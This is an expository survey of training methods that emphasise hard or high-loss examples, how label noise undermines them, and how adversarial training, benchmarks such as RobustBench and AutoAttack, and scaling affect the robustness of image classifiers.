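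Training on only the hardest 128 regions raised mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding all the objects without false alarms, from 67.2 to 69.9 on the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark. On COCO, a harder benchmark, the score rose from 19.7 to 22.6. Training on all the regions reached 68.7 on PASCAL VOC, so selecting the hardest ones added about a point. This selection also replaced a hand-set rule that a quarter of the regions in each step must contain objects, but each step took 1.00 seconds instead of 0.57.

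### The focal loss

Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, worked on detectors that skip the proposal stage and classify about 100,000 locations per image. They kept every location and changed the loss. If p is the probability the network gives to the true class, the usual cross-entropy loss is −log p, and the focal loss is

−(1 − p)^γ · log p.

"Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection" multiplies the cross-entropy loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives the true class, and reports that γ = 2 worked best. With that setting, a confident correct answer (p = 0.9) keeps 1% of its original loss, while a confident mistake (p = 0.1) keeps 81%.

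Suppose an image has 100,000 easy background locations with p = 0.99 and 100 hard locations with p = 0.1. Under cross-entropy, the easy locations have a total loss of about 1,005 and the hard ones about 230, so the easy ones contribute 81% of the loss. Under the focal loss, the totals are 0.1 and 187, and the easy locations' share falls to about 0.05%.

On COCO, the focal loss scored 34.0, compared with 31.1 for cross-entropy with the best fixed weights for objects and background. Raising γ, which increases the focus on hard examples, hurt when taken too far, and γ = 5 scored only 32.2. With a larger network, the focal loss scored 36.0, compared with 32.8 for the best version of online hard example mining. Lin and colleagues also showed where the gain came from. In a trained detector, raising γ hardly changed how the loss was spread over the locations with objects, but it moved the vast majority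 of the background loss onto a small fraction of locations.

The focal loss depends only on p, so minimising its average is empirical risk minimisation with another surrogate loss. At a high score s, the loss is close to exp(−3s), so its tail is still exponential. A linear classifier trained on separable data should therefore end up at the same maximum-margin separator as before, by the theorem of Soudry and colleagues.

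### Three reasons for a high loss

An example can have a high loss because the classifier has something left to learn from it, because its label is ambiguous, or because its label is wrong. Suppose a network gives the true class of an unusual but correctly labelled photograph a probability of 0.3. For another photograph, which shows a cat but is labelled "dog", it gives "dog" a probability of 0.01. Cross-entropy is about four times as high on the mislabelled photograph as on the unusual one, and focal loss is nearly eight times as high. As the network gets better at recognising cats, its loss on the mislabelled photograph rises further.

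Detection data can contain such errors too. If an annotator overlooks a bicycle, its region counts as background, and a detector that correctly finds the bicycle gets a high loss there. A robust loss reduces the influence of examples with large errors, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their loss does the opposite. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021) found in *When does loss-based prioritization fail?* that methods that speed up training by favouring high-loss examples perform worse on noisy and corrupted data.

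Boosting researchers had encountered this problem two decades earlier. In *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, Dietterich (1999) compared AdaBoost with a single decision tree and with bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample of the data and takes an unweighted vote. He replaced 0%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels in nine data sets with wrong ones. The table counts the data sets on which AdaBoost was significantly better, significantly worse, or neither.

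| Wrong labels | AdaBoost against a single tree | AdaBoost against bagging |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 better, 0 worse, 3 ties | 5 better, 0 worse, 4 ties |
| 5% | 3 better, 3 worse, 3 ties | 1 better, 5 worse, 3 ties |
| 10% | 2 better, 3 worse, 4 ties | 1 better, 6 worse, 2 ties |
| 20% | 3 better, 6 worse, 0 ties | 0 better, 6 worse, 3 ties |

Dietterich warns that his significance test finds differences somewhat too often, but the reversal is too large and too regular to come from that alone. He also tracked AdaBoost's weights on a medical data set in which 560 of the 2,800 training examples had wrong labels. AdaBoost soon placed half of the total weight on this fifth of the data, so a mislabelled example had on average four times the weight of a correctly labelled one.

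### Why a gentler convex loss is not enough

Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that replacing AdaBoost's exponential loss with another convex potential can't solve the problem of wrong labels in general. A convex potential is a differentiable convex loss that never rises with the score y·F(x), slopes downwards at zero and approaches zero at high scores. The exponential loss fits this definition, and so do the losses that LogitBoost and MadaBoost use to put less weight on confident mistakes. LogitBoost uses the logistic loss, which penalizes these mistakes far less than the exponential loss does, and MadaBoost uses a loss that grows only linearly once an example is misclassified.

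Long and Servedio's construction has two weak classifiers, which return the first and second coordinates of the input. The combined score is a·x₁ + b·x₂, and the booster sets a and b. The four training examples all have true label +1. They are a "large-margin example" at (1, 0), two "penalisers" at (γ, −γ) and a "puller" at (γ, 5γ). The first classifier alone gets all four right. Random noise then flips each label with a fixed probability.

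With the exponential loss, a noise rate of 10% and γ = 0.05, an example with score s has an expected loss of 0.9·exp(−s) + 0.1·exp(s), which is lowest at s = 1.10. To give the three small examples that score using the first classifier alone, a would have to be 22. The large-margin example would then also score 22, and its flipped labels, one in ten, would add about 360 million to the expected loss, so the booster has to keep a near 1.3.

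It can still reduce the loss by raising b, because this lifts the puller's score five times as fast as it lowers each penaliser's score, and there are only two penalisers. The table compares the best vote that uses the first classifier alone with the best vote overall.

| Example | Input | Score, first classifier alone (a = 1.28, b = 0) | Score, lowest loss (a = 1.27, b = 2.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
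| Large-margin | (1, 0) | 1.28 | 1.27 |
| Penaliser (two copies) | (0.05, −0.05) | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| Puller | (0.05, 0.25) | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| Average expected loss | | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The vote with the lower loss misclassifies both penalisers, which are half of the data. This failure does not require the exponential loss. Any convex loss that slopes downwards at zero rises at least in proportion to the size of a mistake, so the flipped copies of the large-margin example always limit how large a can get. Long and Servedio prove that, for every convex potential and every noise rate between 0 and 50%, some γ produces this failure.

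Two standard safeguards, early stopping and a fixed limit on the total vote weight, don't help either. Rotating the four points about the origin can place the bad solution on a coordinate axis. The booster then reaches it in the first round, too soon for early stopping to help. The limit on vote weight fails on a second data set, which has slightly more weight on an example at (2γ, −γ) than on one at (−γ, 2γ). If γ is small enough, the loss is almost linear over the permitted scores, and the booster reduces it most by giving its whole vote to the first classifier. It then gets the second example wrong, which is nearly half the data.

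Long and Servedio also simulated a version with 21 yes-or-no classifiers and 10% flipped labels. A majority vote of the 21 matches every example's original label. After 100 rounds, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost and slightly lower for the two methods with gentler losses, at 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost.

### Boosters outside the theorem

The theorem does not cover boosters with a non-convex loss, such as Freund's BrownBoost and Boost-by-Majority, which can reduce the weight of an example that stays misclassified. It also does not cover boosters that arrange weak classifiers in a branching program, where the outputs so far determine which classifier is applied to an example next. Some of these provably tolerate random label noise, and at noise rates below 25% they can classify all four examples in the construction correctly. Since γ depends on the noise rate, a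 convex booster might also tolerate noise that is low enough for the margin its weak classifiers allow.

The choice of weak classifiers also matters. In *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) attribute the failure to using only linear separators, rather than to the loss or the algorithm. The worked example supports them, because a model that could score each input separately could give all four examples a score of 1.10 and make no mistakes. This argument applies only partly to neural networks, because it assumes that right and wrong labels for the same input average out. A typical image occurs once, with one label, and Byrd and Lipton found that a large network can fit that label even when it is wrong.

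### Discarding the highest losses first

DRO with free weights, such as CVaR, is vulnerable to wrong labels because it gives more weight to the examples with the highest losses. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested this on COMPAS, a data set of criminal records used to predict reoffending. CVaR and Pearson DRO were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply during training. Both became stable after the researchers removed the 1,000 training examples, out of 5,049, that ERM fitted worst. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made both methods poor and unstable again but hardly affected ERM.

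Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), sorts each batch by loss, ignores the small fraction ε with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. With a batch of 200, ε = 1% and CVaR at the 20% level, it skips the two highest-loss examples and trains on roughly the next 40. The skipped examples stay in the data and can be used again later if their losses fall. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

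| Data set | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Pearson DRO | Pearson DRO with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

DORO improved every worst-group figure, though some gains are smaller than the margin of error, which is about three points for Pearson DRO on CelebA. Training also became somewhat steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of CVaR's worst-group accuracy between epochs fell from 21 points to 17 with DORO, still above the 9 points for ERM.

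The user must choose ε without knowing how many labels are wrong. On CelebA the best value was 0.5%, and larger values eventually lowered both average and worst-group accuracy. One likely reason is that the smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so with ε = 1% DORO could discard the entire group if its members had the highest losses. Zhai and colleagues used group labels in the validation set to avoid bad settings, and they found no satisfactory way to select a model without them.

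The theorems for DORO show that the classifier minimising its objective does nearly as well as if the data had been clean, but they do not show that training finds this classifier. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the DORO algorithm has no convergence guarantee and that its filtering can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data.

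### Selecting what the network can still learn

*Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* (Mindermann et al., 2022) introduces RHO-LOSS, which first trains a small model on held-out data. It then ranks the examples in each large batch by their reducible loss, which is the main network's loss minus the small model's loss, and trains the main network on the highest-ranked examples.

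An example the main network has already learned might have a loss of 0.05 under that network and 0.04 under the model trained on held-out data, so its reducible loss is 0.01. A cat labelled "dog" might have losses of 4.6 and 4.5, because nothing in the held-out data supports that label, so its reducible loss is 0.1. A correctly labelled example that the main network has not yet learned might have losses of 1.6 and 0.3, so its reducible loss is 1.3. Ranking by reducible loss puts this last example first, whereas ranking by the main network's loss alone would put the mislabelled cat first.

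The small model can be much less accurate than the main network and still be useful for ranking examples. According to *No Train No Gain* (2023), the method requires extra computation for three steps: training the small model, running it once over the whole training set, and computing the main network's loss on examples that are then left out of the training update. Several training runs can share the first two steps.

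RHO-LOSS filters out only label errors that the small model cannot predict. If annotators consistently label huskies as wolves, the small model learns the same mistake from the held-out data, and the wrong labels look learnable. The method can also skip examples from rare groups as if they were noise, because a small model that has seen few waterbirds on land will have a high loss on them. Mindermann and colleagues want to avoid outliers that are unlikely to occur at test time, whereas group DRO is designed to protect rare cases.

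### Giving more weight to certain labels

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reweighting Improves Conditional Risk Bounds*, give ambiguous inputs less weight from the start. Each input's weight is an estimate of 2q − 1, where q is the probability that the best possible classifier gives the right label there. An input with q = 0.95 has a weight of 0.9, and one with q = 0.55 has a weight of 0.1. They call 2q − 1 the margin, but it measures how certain the label is, unlike a voting margin or an input margin.

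Their theorem bounds the excess error, or how much more often the trained classifier errs than the best one. The usual bound for ERM is proportional to 1/m, where m is the smallest certainty of any input, so a few ambiguous inputs weaken the guarantee everywhere. With the weights, the bound for inputs whose certainty exceeds c is proportional to 1/c instead. If m = 0.01 and c = 0.1, the bound is ten times tighter on those inputs. Over all inputs, the guarantee is generally no better than for ERM unless ambiguous inputs are rare enough.

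Zhang and colleagues also prove that no method can substantially improve on this bound in the worst case, and that ERM can do worse on the confident inputs. But their experiments use only synthetic data, and the theory assumes that training can minimise the weighted 0-1 error exactly. The weights don't help against the uniform noise that Long and Servedio studied. If noise flips 10% of otherwise certain labels everywhere, every input gets the same weight of 0.8, so the method is equivalent to ERM.

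RHO-LOSS and this theory both give less weight to ambiguous examples, but they treat easy ones differently. A clear photograph that the network learned in the first epoch keeps its full weight under Zhang and colleagues' scheme, while RHO-LOSS stops selecting it. RHO-LOSS is designed to use training steps efficiently, and repeating a known example wastes one. Zhang and colleagues ask which classifier a limited sample supports, and a clearly labelled example remains good evidence for that however early the network learned it.

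## How adversarial training works and how robust it makes image classifiers

Unlike reweighting, adversarial training constructs new images at every step. For each image, it looks for the change δ in the perturbation set S that gives the current network the highest loss L. It follows the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, choosing the network's parameters θ to minimise the average of this highest loss over all images.

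Adversarial training attacks the network by searching S, the set of allowed changes to an image, for the change that gives the highest loss. It then trains the network on the changed images to lower the average of these losses. On CIFAR-10, S usually lets each of an image's 3,072 colour values shift by at most 8/255 of the full range. If the highest loss for an image is small enough, no change in S can fool the network on that image, whichever attack produces it.

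### One training step

Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for a large network, so PGD approximates it. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical recipe, in which each training step works as follows.

1. Draw a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 images with their labels.
2. Add a random change δ from the perturbation set to each image.
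3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each altered image, and shift every colour value by 2/255 in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. If a value is now more than 8/255 from its original, move it back to that limit.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the attack has taken ten steps. The network's parameters stay fixed throughout.
6. Update the parameters with one gradient step on the loss at the altered images.

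In symbols, steps 3 and 4 replace δ with

proj_S( δ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x + δ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and proj_S is the projection back into S. Suppose a colour value starts 3/255 below its original and the gradient always points upwards. The value moves to 1/255 below, then 1/255 above, and reaches the upper limit on the sixth step. Even a value that starts at the lower limit can reach the upper one in eight steps, so ten steps are enough to cross the whole range.

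Each batch needs a new attack because the network changes with every training step. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

PGD could get stuck at a poor local maximum. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The resulting changes to each image were far apart, often at nearly right angles to each other, but their losses were almost the same, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their experiments can't rule out a rare, much higher maximum that PGD never reaches.

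### Why one-step attacks can fail

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of full length ε. This step would find the worst change if the loss were linear across the perturbation set. Training on it takes only two gradient computations per batch, one for the attack and one for the update. But training can make the loss nonlinear, so that the single-step attack fails even though the network is not robust.

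Suppose the loss on an image is 0.1, rises to 3 when the image moves 4/255 along the gradient's sign, and falls back to 0.1 at 8/255. A one-step attack of length 8/255 jumps over the peak and lands where the loss is low. PGD with steps of 2/255 climbs to the peak and stays near it, where the network gives the true class a probability of only about 5%. Training on the one-step result does not lower this peak. Researchers call this gradient masking, because the gradient no longer leads the attack to the network's errors.

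The failure can appear suddenly during training, which is called catastrophic overfitting. The network still withstands the one-step attack, but its accuracy under PGD collapses. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) shows this happening in the ninth epoch of one-step training at 16/255. Lin links the collapse to abnormal adversarial examples, altered images that fail to mislead the network even though the attack was meant to raise the loss. Training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. A penalty that suppresses these examples can prevent the collapse, as can small, adaptive changes to the network's weights during training, which disrupt the shortcuts it uses to resist the one-step attack.

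One-step training can still work with suitable safeguards. On RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, *Fast is better than free* (2020) has robust accuracy of 43.21% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) has 43.93%. The larger network of Mądry and colleagues, trained with PGD, has 44.04%.

### Separating clean errors from boundary errors

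A classifier can fail under attack because it already misclassifies the unaltered image, or because it classifies that image correctly but has a decision boundary within the attacker's reach. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) therefore writes

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that an attack can turn into mistakes. The paper's method, TRADES, has a separate term for each kind of error. In its usual form for neural networks, it minimises

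average over (x, y) of [ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ],

where p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network assigns to x. The KL divergence is zero when the altered image gets the same probabilities as the original, and grows as they move apart. This second term does not use the label. The constant β sets how much stability counts compared with accuracy on unaltered images.

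TRADES can give a higher loss to an image that the network classifies more confidently, if the prediction for that image is far less stable under attack. For example, in a problem with two classes, the network might give the true class of one image a probability of 0.9, which an attack lowers to 0.4. The clean loss is 0.11 and the KL divergence is 0.55, so with β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues use, the total is 0.11 + 5 × 0.55 = 2.86. For a second image, the probability is 0.6 and falls only to 0.5 under attack. The clean loss is 0.51 and the KL divergence is 0.02, for a total of 0.61.

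RobustBench scores show that this objective trades a higher clean error for a lower boundary error. The TRADES network and the network of Mądry and colleagues have the same 34-layer architecture. The TRADES network has a clean error of 15.1%, compared with 12.9% for the other network, but its boundary error is 31.8%, compared with 43.1%. Its total error under attack is therefore about nine percentage points lower. The comparison slightly favors the TRADES network because its perturbation limit is 7.9/255 instead of 8/255.

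### How to measure robust accuracy

AutoAttack avoids the inflated scores that weak attacks produce by running four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. A third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, alters random square patches and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to a mistake. Because it uses no gradients, it can succeed where gradient masking defeats the others.

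Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, used it to retest more than 50 defences, as Talluri (2026) recounts in *AUTO-ART*. Robust accuracy fell in all but one case, often by more than ten points. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a small demonstration of how stronger attacks lower measured accuracy. One network classified 46 of 50 unaltered images correctly. It classified 29 correctly under a standard PGD attack, 27 under the first of AutoAttack's PGD variants, and 26 when the second was added.

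Robust accuracy also depends on how much access the attacker has to the model. In their original tests, Mądry and colleagues measured 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box attacks and over 64% under transfer attacks.

Croce and colleagues accept a defence into the ranking only if it meets three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the input are in general not zero.
- It gives the same output every time for the same input.
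- It does not run an optimisation procedure while classifying an image.

Defences that break these rules often make gradients harder to use without making the classifier much more robust. Randomised defences with a mathematical guarantee can be an exception.

Even within these rules, a fixed set of attacks can miss a weakness. Croce and colleagues therefore also accept results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested, and publish the lowest robust accuracy known for each model. Adaptive attacks take a lot of time and differ from one defence to the next, so the ranking does not require them for every entry.

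MeanSparse is an operation that suppresses small variations in the signals inside a trained network. Adding it to the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues seemed to raise robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that computed its gradients through a smooth substitute for the operation lowered this to 73.10%, below the original network's score. Another defence on RobustBench models the network's computation as a differential equation. Its robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers also tested it on adversarial examples made on a related network. Four other published defences have clean accuracies of 89% to 94% but robust accuracies below 1.5%.

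The same problem affects defences outside the ranking. Diffusion purification uses an image generator to remove adversarial changes before classification. Talluri reports that the defence's robustness collapses once the attacker computes the gradients correctly and samples enough of the random outputs. TRADES can also mask gradients at some settings of β, the batch size and the learning rate, so a trained network needs testing whatever method was used to train it.

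### What a certificate adds

A classifier that withstands every known attack may still fail against an unknown one. A certificate proves that no change in the perturbation set can alter the decision. For a linear classifier, a positive worst-case score, y·f(x) − ε‖w‖₁, proves this. For a neural network, one approach starts with the range each pixel may take and calculates a range for every unit, layer by layer. The image is certified if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class. These ranges may include values that never occur together, so the method can fail to certify an image that is safe.

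One network on RobustBench has both a provable robust accuracy, 32.24%, and an accuracy under AutoAttack, 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy must lie between those figures. That range is narrow, but the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The highest-ranked network's 73.71% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and it has no comparable proven lower bound. Proofs of robustness also depend on correct software, and according to Talluri, a benchmark called SoundnessBench revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

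### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

The table gives selected results, in per cent, from RobustBench as of April 2026. Robust accuracy is the lowest known value at a perturbation limit of 8/255, except for TRADES, which uses a slightly different limit.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.00 | 94.78 |
| PGD training, Mądry and colleagues (2017) | 87.14 | 44.04 | 43.10 |
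| TRADES (2019) | 84.92 | 53.08 | 31.84 |
| Extra unlabelled images (2019) | 89.69 | 59.53 | 30.16 |
| Larger network and extra images (2020) | 91.10 | 65.87 | 25.23 |
| 50 million synthetic images (2023) | 93.25 | 70.69 | 22.56 |
| 300 million synthetic images, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.68 | 73.71 | 19.97 |

The ordinary network gets nearly 95% of the unaltered images right and none of them after the attack. Adversarial training helps a great deal, but even the best network fails on about a quarter of the images. The ranking had no entry later than 2024, so it may not reflect the newest methods.

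CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images divided among 100 classes instead of ten. Its highest robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%, again at 8/255, with a clean accuracy of 75.22%. Tests on ImageNet, whose images are larger, usually allow changes of only 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports an average robust accuracy of 46.69% and an average clean accuracy of 73.12% across 30 robust ImageNet models. Comparing these figures directly with those for CIFAR is misleading because the ImageNet perturbations are smaller.

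### Larger networks and synthetic images

Some entries on RobustBench help separate the causes of this progress. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) trained several networks with one million synthetic images. Robust accuracy was 56.66% for a network with 18 layers, 60.73% for a wider one with 28 layers, 64.20% for a still wider one with 70 layers and 64.58% for one with 106 layers. The increase from 70 to 106 layers added only 0.38 percentage points.

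Extra data can improve robustness even more. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reported 57.14% robust accuracy with CIFAR-10's own training images and 65.87% with extra images, using the same 70-layer architecture. Synthetic images can provide much of this benefit without new photographs. An image generator trained on the existing data can produce as many new examples as training requires.

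Bartoldson and colleagues measured how these factors work together. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the test loss with

loss = A/N^p + B/D^q + E.

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The constants A, p and q are positive, while B and E depend on the quality of the images. A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second, but neither can reduce E. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of synthetic and real images and is zero when those statistics match. Their generators had FIDs from 35.54 to 1.65.

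With good synthetic images, the best way to use more computing power is to enlarge the network and the data set at roughly the same rate. With 100 times as much computing power, the estimated best combination is a network about 9 times the size and about 11 times as many images. With the worst images, it is a network about 29 times the size and only 3.5 times as many images, because adding poor data helps less.

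At the computing budget of the previous record holder, the fitted formula favoured a smaller network trained on more images. That network, with 79 million parameters, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network, which had 267 million. A network trained with a larger budget set the 73.71% record. Another network reached 71.7% after training only on synthetic images, although most of the best runs used one real image for every seven synthetic ones.

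### A predicted limit near 90%

The constant E implies a limit on robust accuracy that scaling cannot raise. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. They estimate that reaching this level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. Their record network used a little over 10²¹ operations, about a billionth as many.

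This is a long extrapolation from networks with robust accuracies of around 70%, and a new architecture or training method could change the curve. But Bartoldson and colleagues also found a reason to expect some limit. They showed three members of their team the 2,629 altered test images that fooled their best network, and the people's average accuracy was 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions.

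If people correctly classified all 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full altered test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 would score 85.31%. The human figure is close to the limit predicted by the formula, although the two calculations use quite different evidence.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the object named by the label. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. Some invalid images had become too ambiguous to recognise. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had created something that looked like another class, and most participants made the same mistake as the network.

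These images come from attacks on a robust network. Alterations that mean nothing to a person often change an ordinary network's answer. A robust network resists many of them, so a successful attack has to alter more of what people also use to recognise the object. The fixed limit of 8/255 is then a poor way to ensure that an image keeps its meaning.

Removing the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. Invalid images therefore explain part of the shortfall, but a gap of about 17 points between humans and the network remains. The human figures are uncertain because the sample is small and the participants belonged to the research team. Nobody designed the images to fool these participants, so the human accuracy of 90.46% does not measure how people would perform under a direct attack.

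### More data without adversarial training

Training on large collections of ordinary images might make networks more robust without any search for adversarial examples. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correct answers that become wrong after an image is altered. The alterations included random changes, geometric masks, added objects, common corruptions and changes of artistic style.

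The attack success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower on average for models with ten times as much training data, and 13.4 points lower for models with ten times as many parameters. The fitted formula predicts a success rate of about 36% for the smallest training set and 23% for the largest. Models trained on more data also tend to be larger, and the estimate for training data does not account for this.

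Data selection also matters. DINOv2-G, which learned without human labels from a carefully selected dataset, had the lowest success rate, at 10.3%. Two SigLIP models came close but used about 155 times as much data.

These results don't show that scale can replace adversarial training. The attacks had no access to the models' gradients and did not search a small perturbation set for each network's worst input. A network could do well on these tests and still have almost no robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Zimmerli and colleagues also did not limit the size of the changes, so their success rates and the CIFAR-10 scores measure different kinds of robustness.

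### The cost in clean accuracy

Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinarily trained ones. The fairest comparison is between models with the same architecture, because otherwise the gap also reflects improvements in network design. The table gives averages in per cent, with the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Robust models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss against matched architecture |
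|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 8.52 |

For about half of the models, Bunzel had no published result for the exact architecture and used the result for a related one. With exact matches only, the average loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 13.96 points, but that average covers only ten models. The loss on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 hardly changes.

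The gap in accuracy on unaltered images is larger when robust models are compared with the best ordinary classifier of any architecture, averaging 12 points for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 18 points for ImageNet. Even the ten most robust ImageNet models are about 13 points less accurate than the best ordinary one. This larger gap matters to someone choosing a classifier, but it overstates the effect of adversarial training itself.

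On CIFAR-10, the top-ranked robust networks now lose much less clean accuracy. The leading network on RobustBench scores only 1.1 points below the ordinary network on clean images, compared with 7.6 points for the network of Mądry and colleagues. However, the leading network is much larger, and its additional training images might also have improved an ordinary network. Another entry, MixedNUTS, combines an ordinary network with a robust one and achieves a clean accuracy of 95.19% and a robust accuracy of 69.71%.

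Whether adversarial training is worth the lost accuracy on unaltered images depends on how often attacks occur. If every attack is as effective as AutoAttack and all other inputs resemble the test images, the network of Mądry and colleagues makes fewer mistakes overall than the ordinary one only when attackers alter more than about 15% of the inputs. For the leading network, the threshold is about 1.5%. A user who considers deliberately caused mistakes especially harmful would accept the lost accuracy even if attacks were less frequent.

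### Larger and unfamiliar perturbations

Adversarial training doesn't directly reward robustness outside its perturbation set. An image whose decision first changes at 9/255 counts as robust at 8/255, just like one whose decision first changes at 50/255. But when training uses a larger set, more of the altered images lose their original meaning. With a limit of half the full colour range, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can then do better than guessing, so robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at most 10%.

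An attacker who uses a different norm can also make changes outside the set allowed in training. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a change with an l2 length of about 1.74. Changing only three values from 0 to 1 gives almost the same length, 1.73, but far exceeds the l-infinity limit of 8/255. Even the smaller l2 limit of 0.5 in Bunzel's table allows an attacker to shift a single value by half its range.

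Natural changes to an image can also fall outside the set of perturbations used in training. Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with severe artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks trained against l-infinity attacks scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Ford and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy under low contrast. Fog is an unfavourable case, though, since adversarial training improves average accuracy across all the common corruptions in the same benchmark.

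Classifiers are harder to defend when an attacker can choose among several ways of changing an image. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Average performance has improved over time, but in the worst case the models did worse than random guessing.

Training a classifier on one kind of image change can also make it robust to similar changes. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, covering half of the training images with semi-transparent geometric masks. The models became more robust to masks with new shapes but not to masks with new colours. Six people tested on a simpler ten-class task had little trouble with the masks, averaging over 93% accuracy even at the highest opacity.

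## Whether adversarial training converges to a robust classifier

Adversarial training is a two-player game, as AdaBoost is, but researchers know much less about what it converges to. AdaBoost's payoff is linear in both the example weights and the vote weights, so von Neumann's theorem guarantees that the game has the same value whichever player moves first. In adversarial training, the loss is neither convex in the network's parameters θ nor concave in the change δ to an input. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and either player can get stuck at a poor local optimum.

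### Following the gradient at the worst input

Each training step lowers the loss at the change δ that the attack has just found. The worst-case loss, φ(θ) = max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y), need not fall with it, because the worst δ can move whenever θ does. Mądry and colleagues justify the step with Danskin's theorem, a classical result about functions defined as maxima. If the gradient of the loss with respect to θ is continuous, the rate at which φ changes in a direction h is

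φ′(θ; h) = max over δ* of h · ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y),

where δ* ranges over all the changes that attain the maximum. If only one change attains it, the gradient of φ is the gradient of the loss at that change, and the trainer can ignore the movement of δ*.

Mądry and colleagues concluded that a step against the gradient at any worst-case change lowers the worst-case loss, φ. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* refutes this with a counterexample. The conclusion can fail when several changes tie for the highest loss. Suppose a model has two parameters, and changes A and B tie with a loss of 1. The gradient is (2, 1) at A and (−1, 1) at B. A step of −0.1 times A's gradient lowers the loss at A to 0.5 but raises the loss at B to 1.1. A step of −0.1 times B's gradient lowers the loss at B to 0.8 but raises the loss at A to 1.1. The worst-case loss rises either way, and a smaller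 step only makes the rise smaller. Moving the parameters by (0, −0.1) would lower both losses to 0.9, but finding that direction requires both gradients.

Exact ties are rare, but a near tie causes the same problem if the step is long enough. Near ties may be common, since PGD restarted from many points found widely separated changes to the input with almost the same loss. This doesn't show how often the gradients at those changes conflict as badly as in the example, but the progress on CIFAR-10 suggests that they don't do so often enough to stop training from working.

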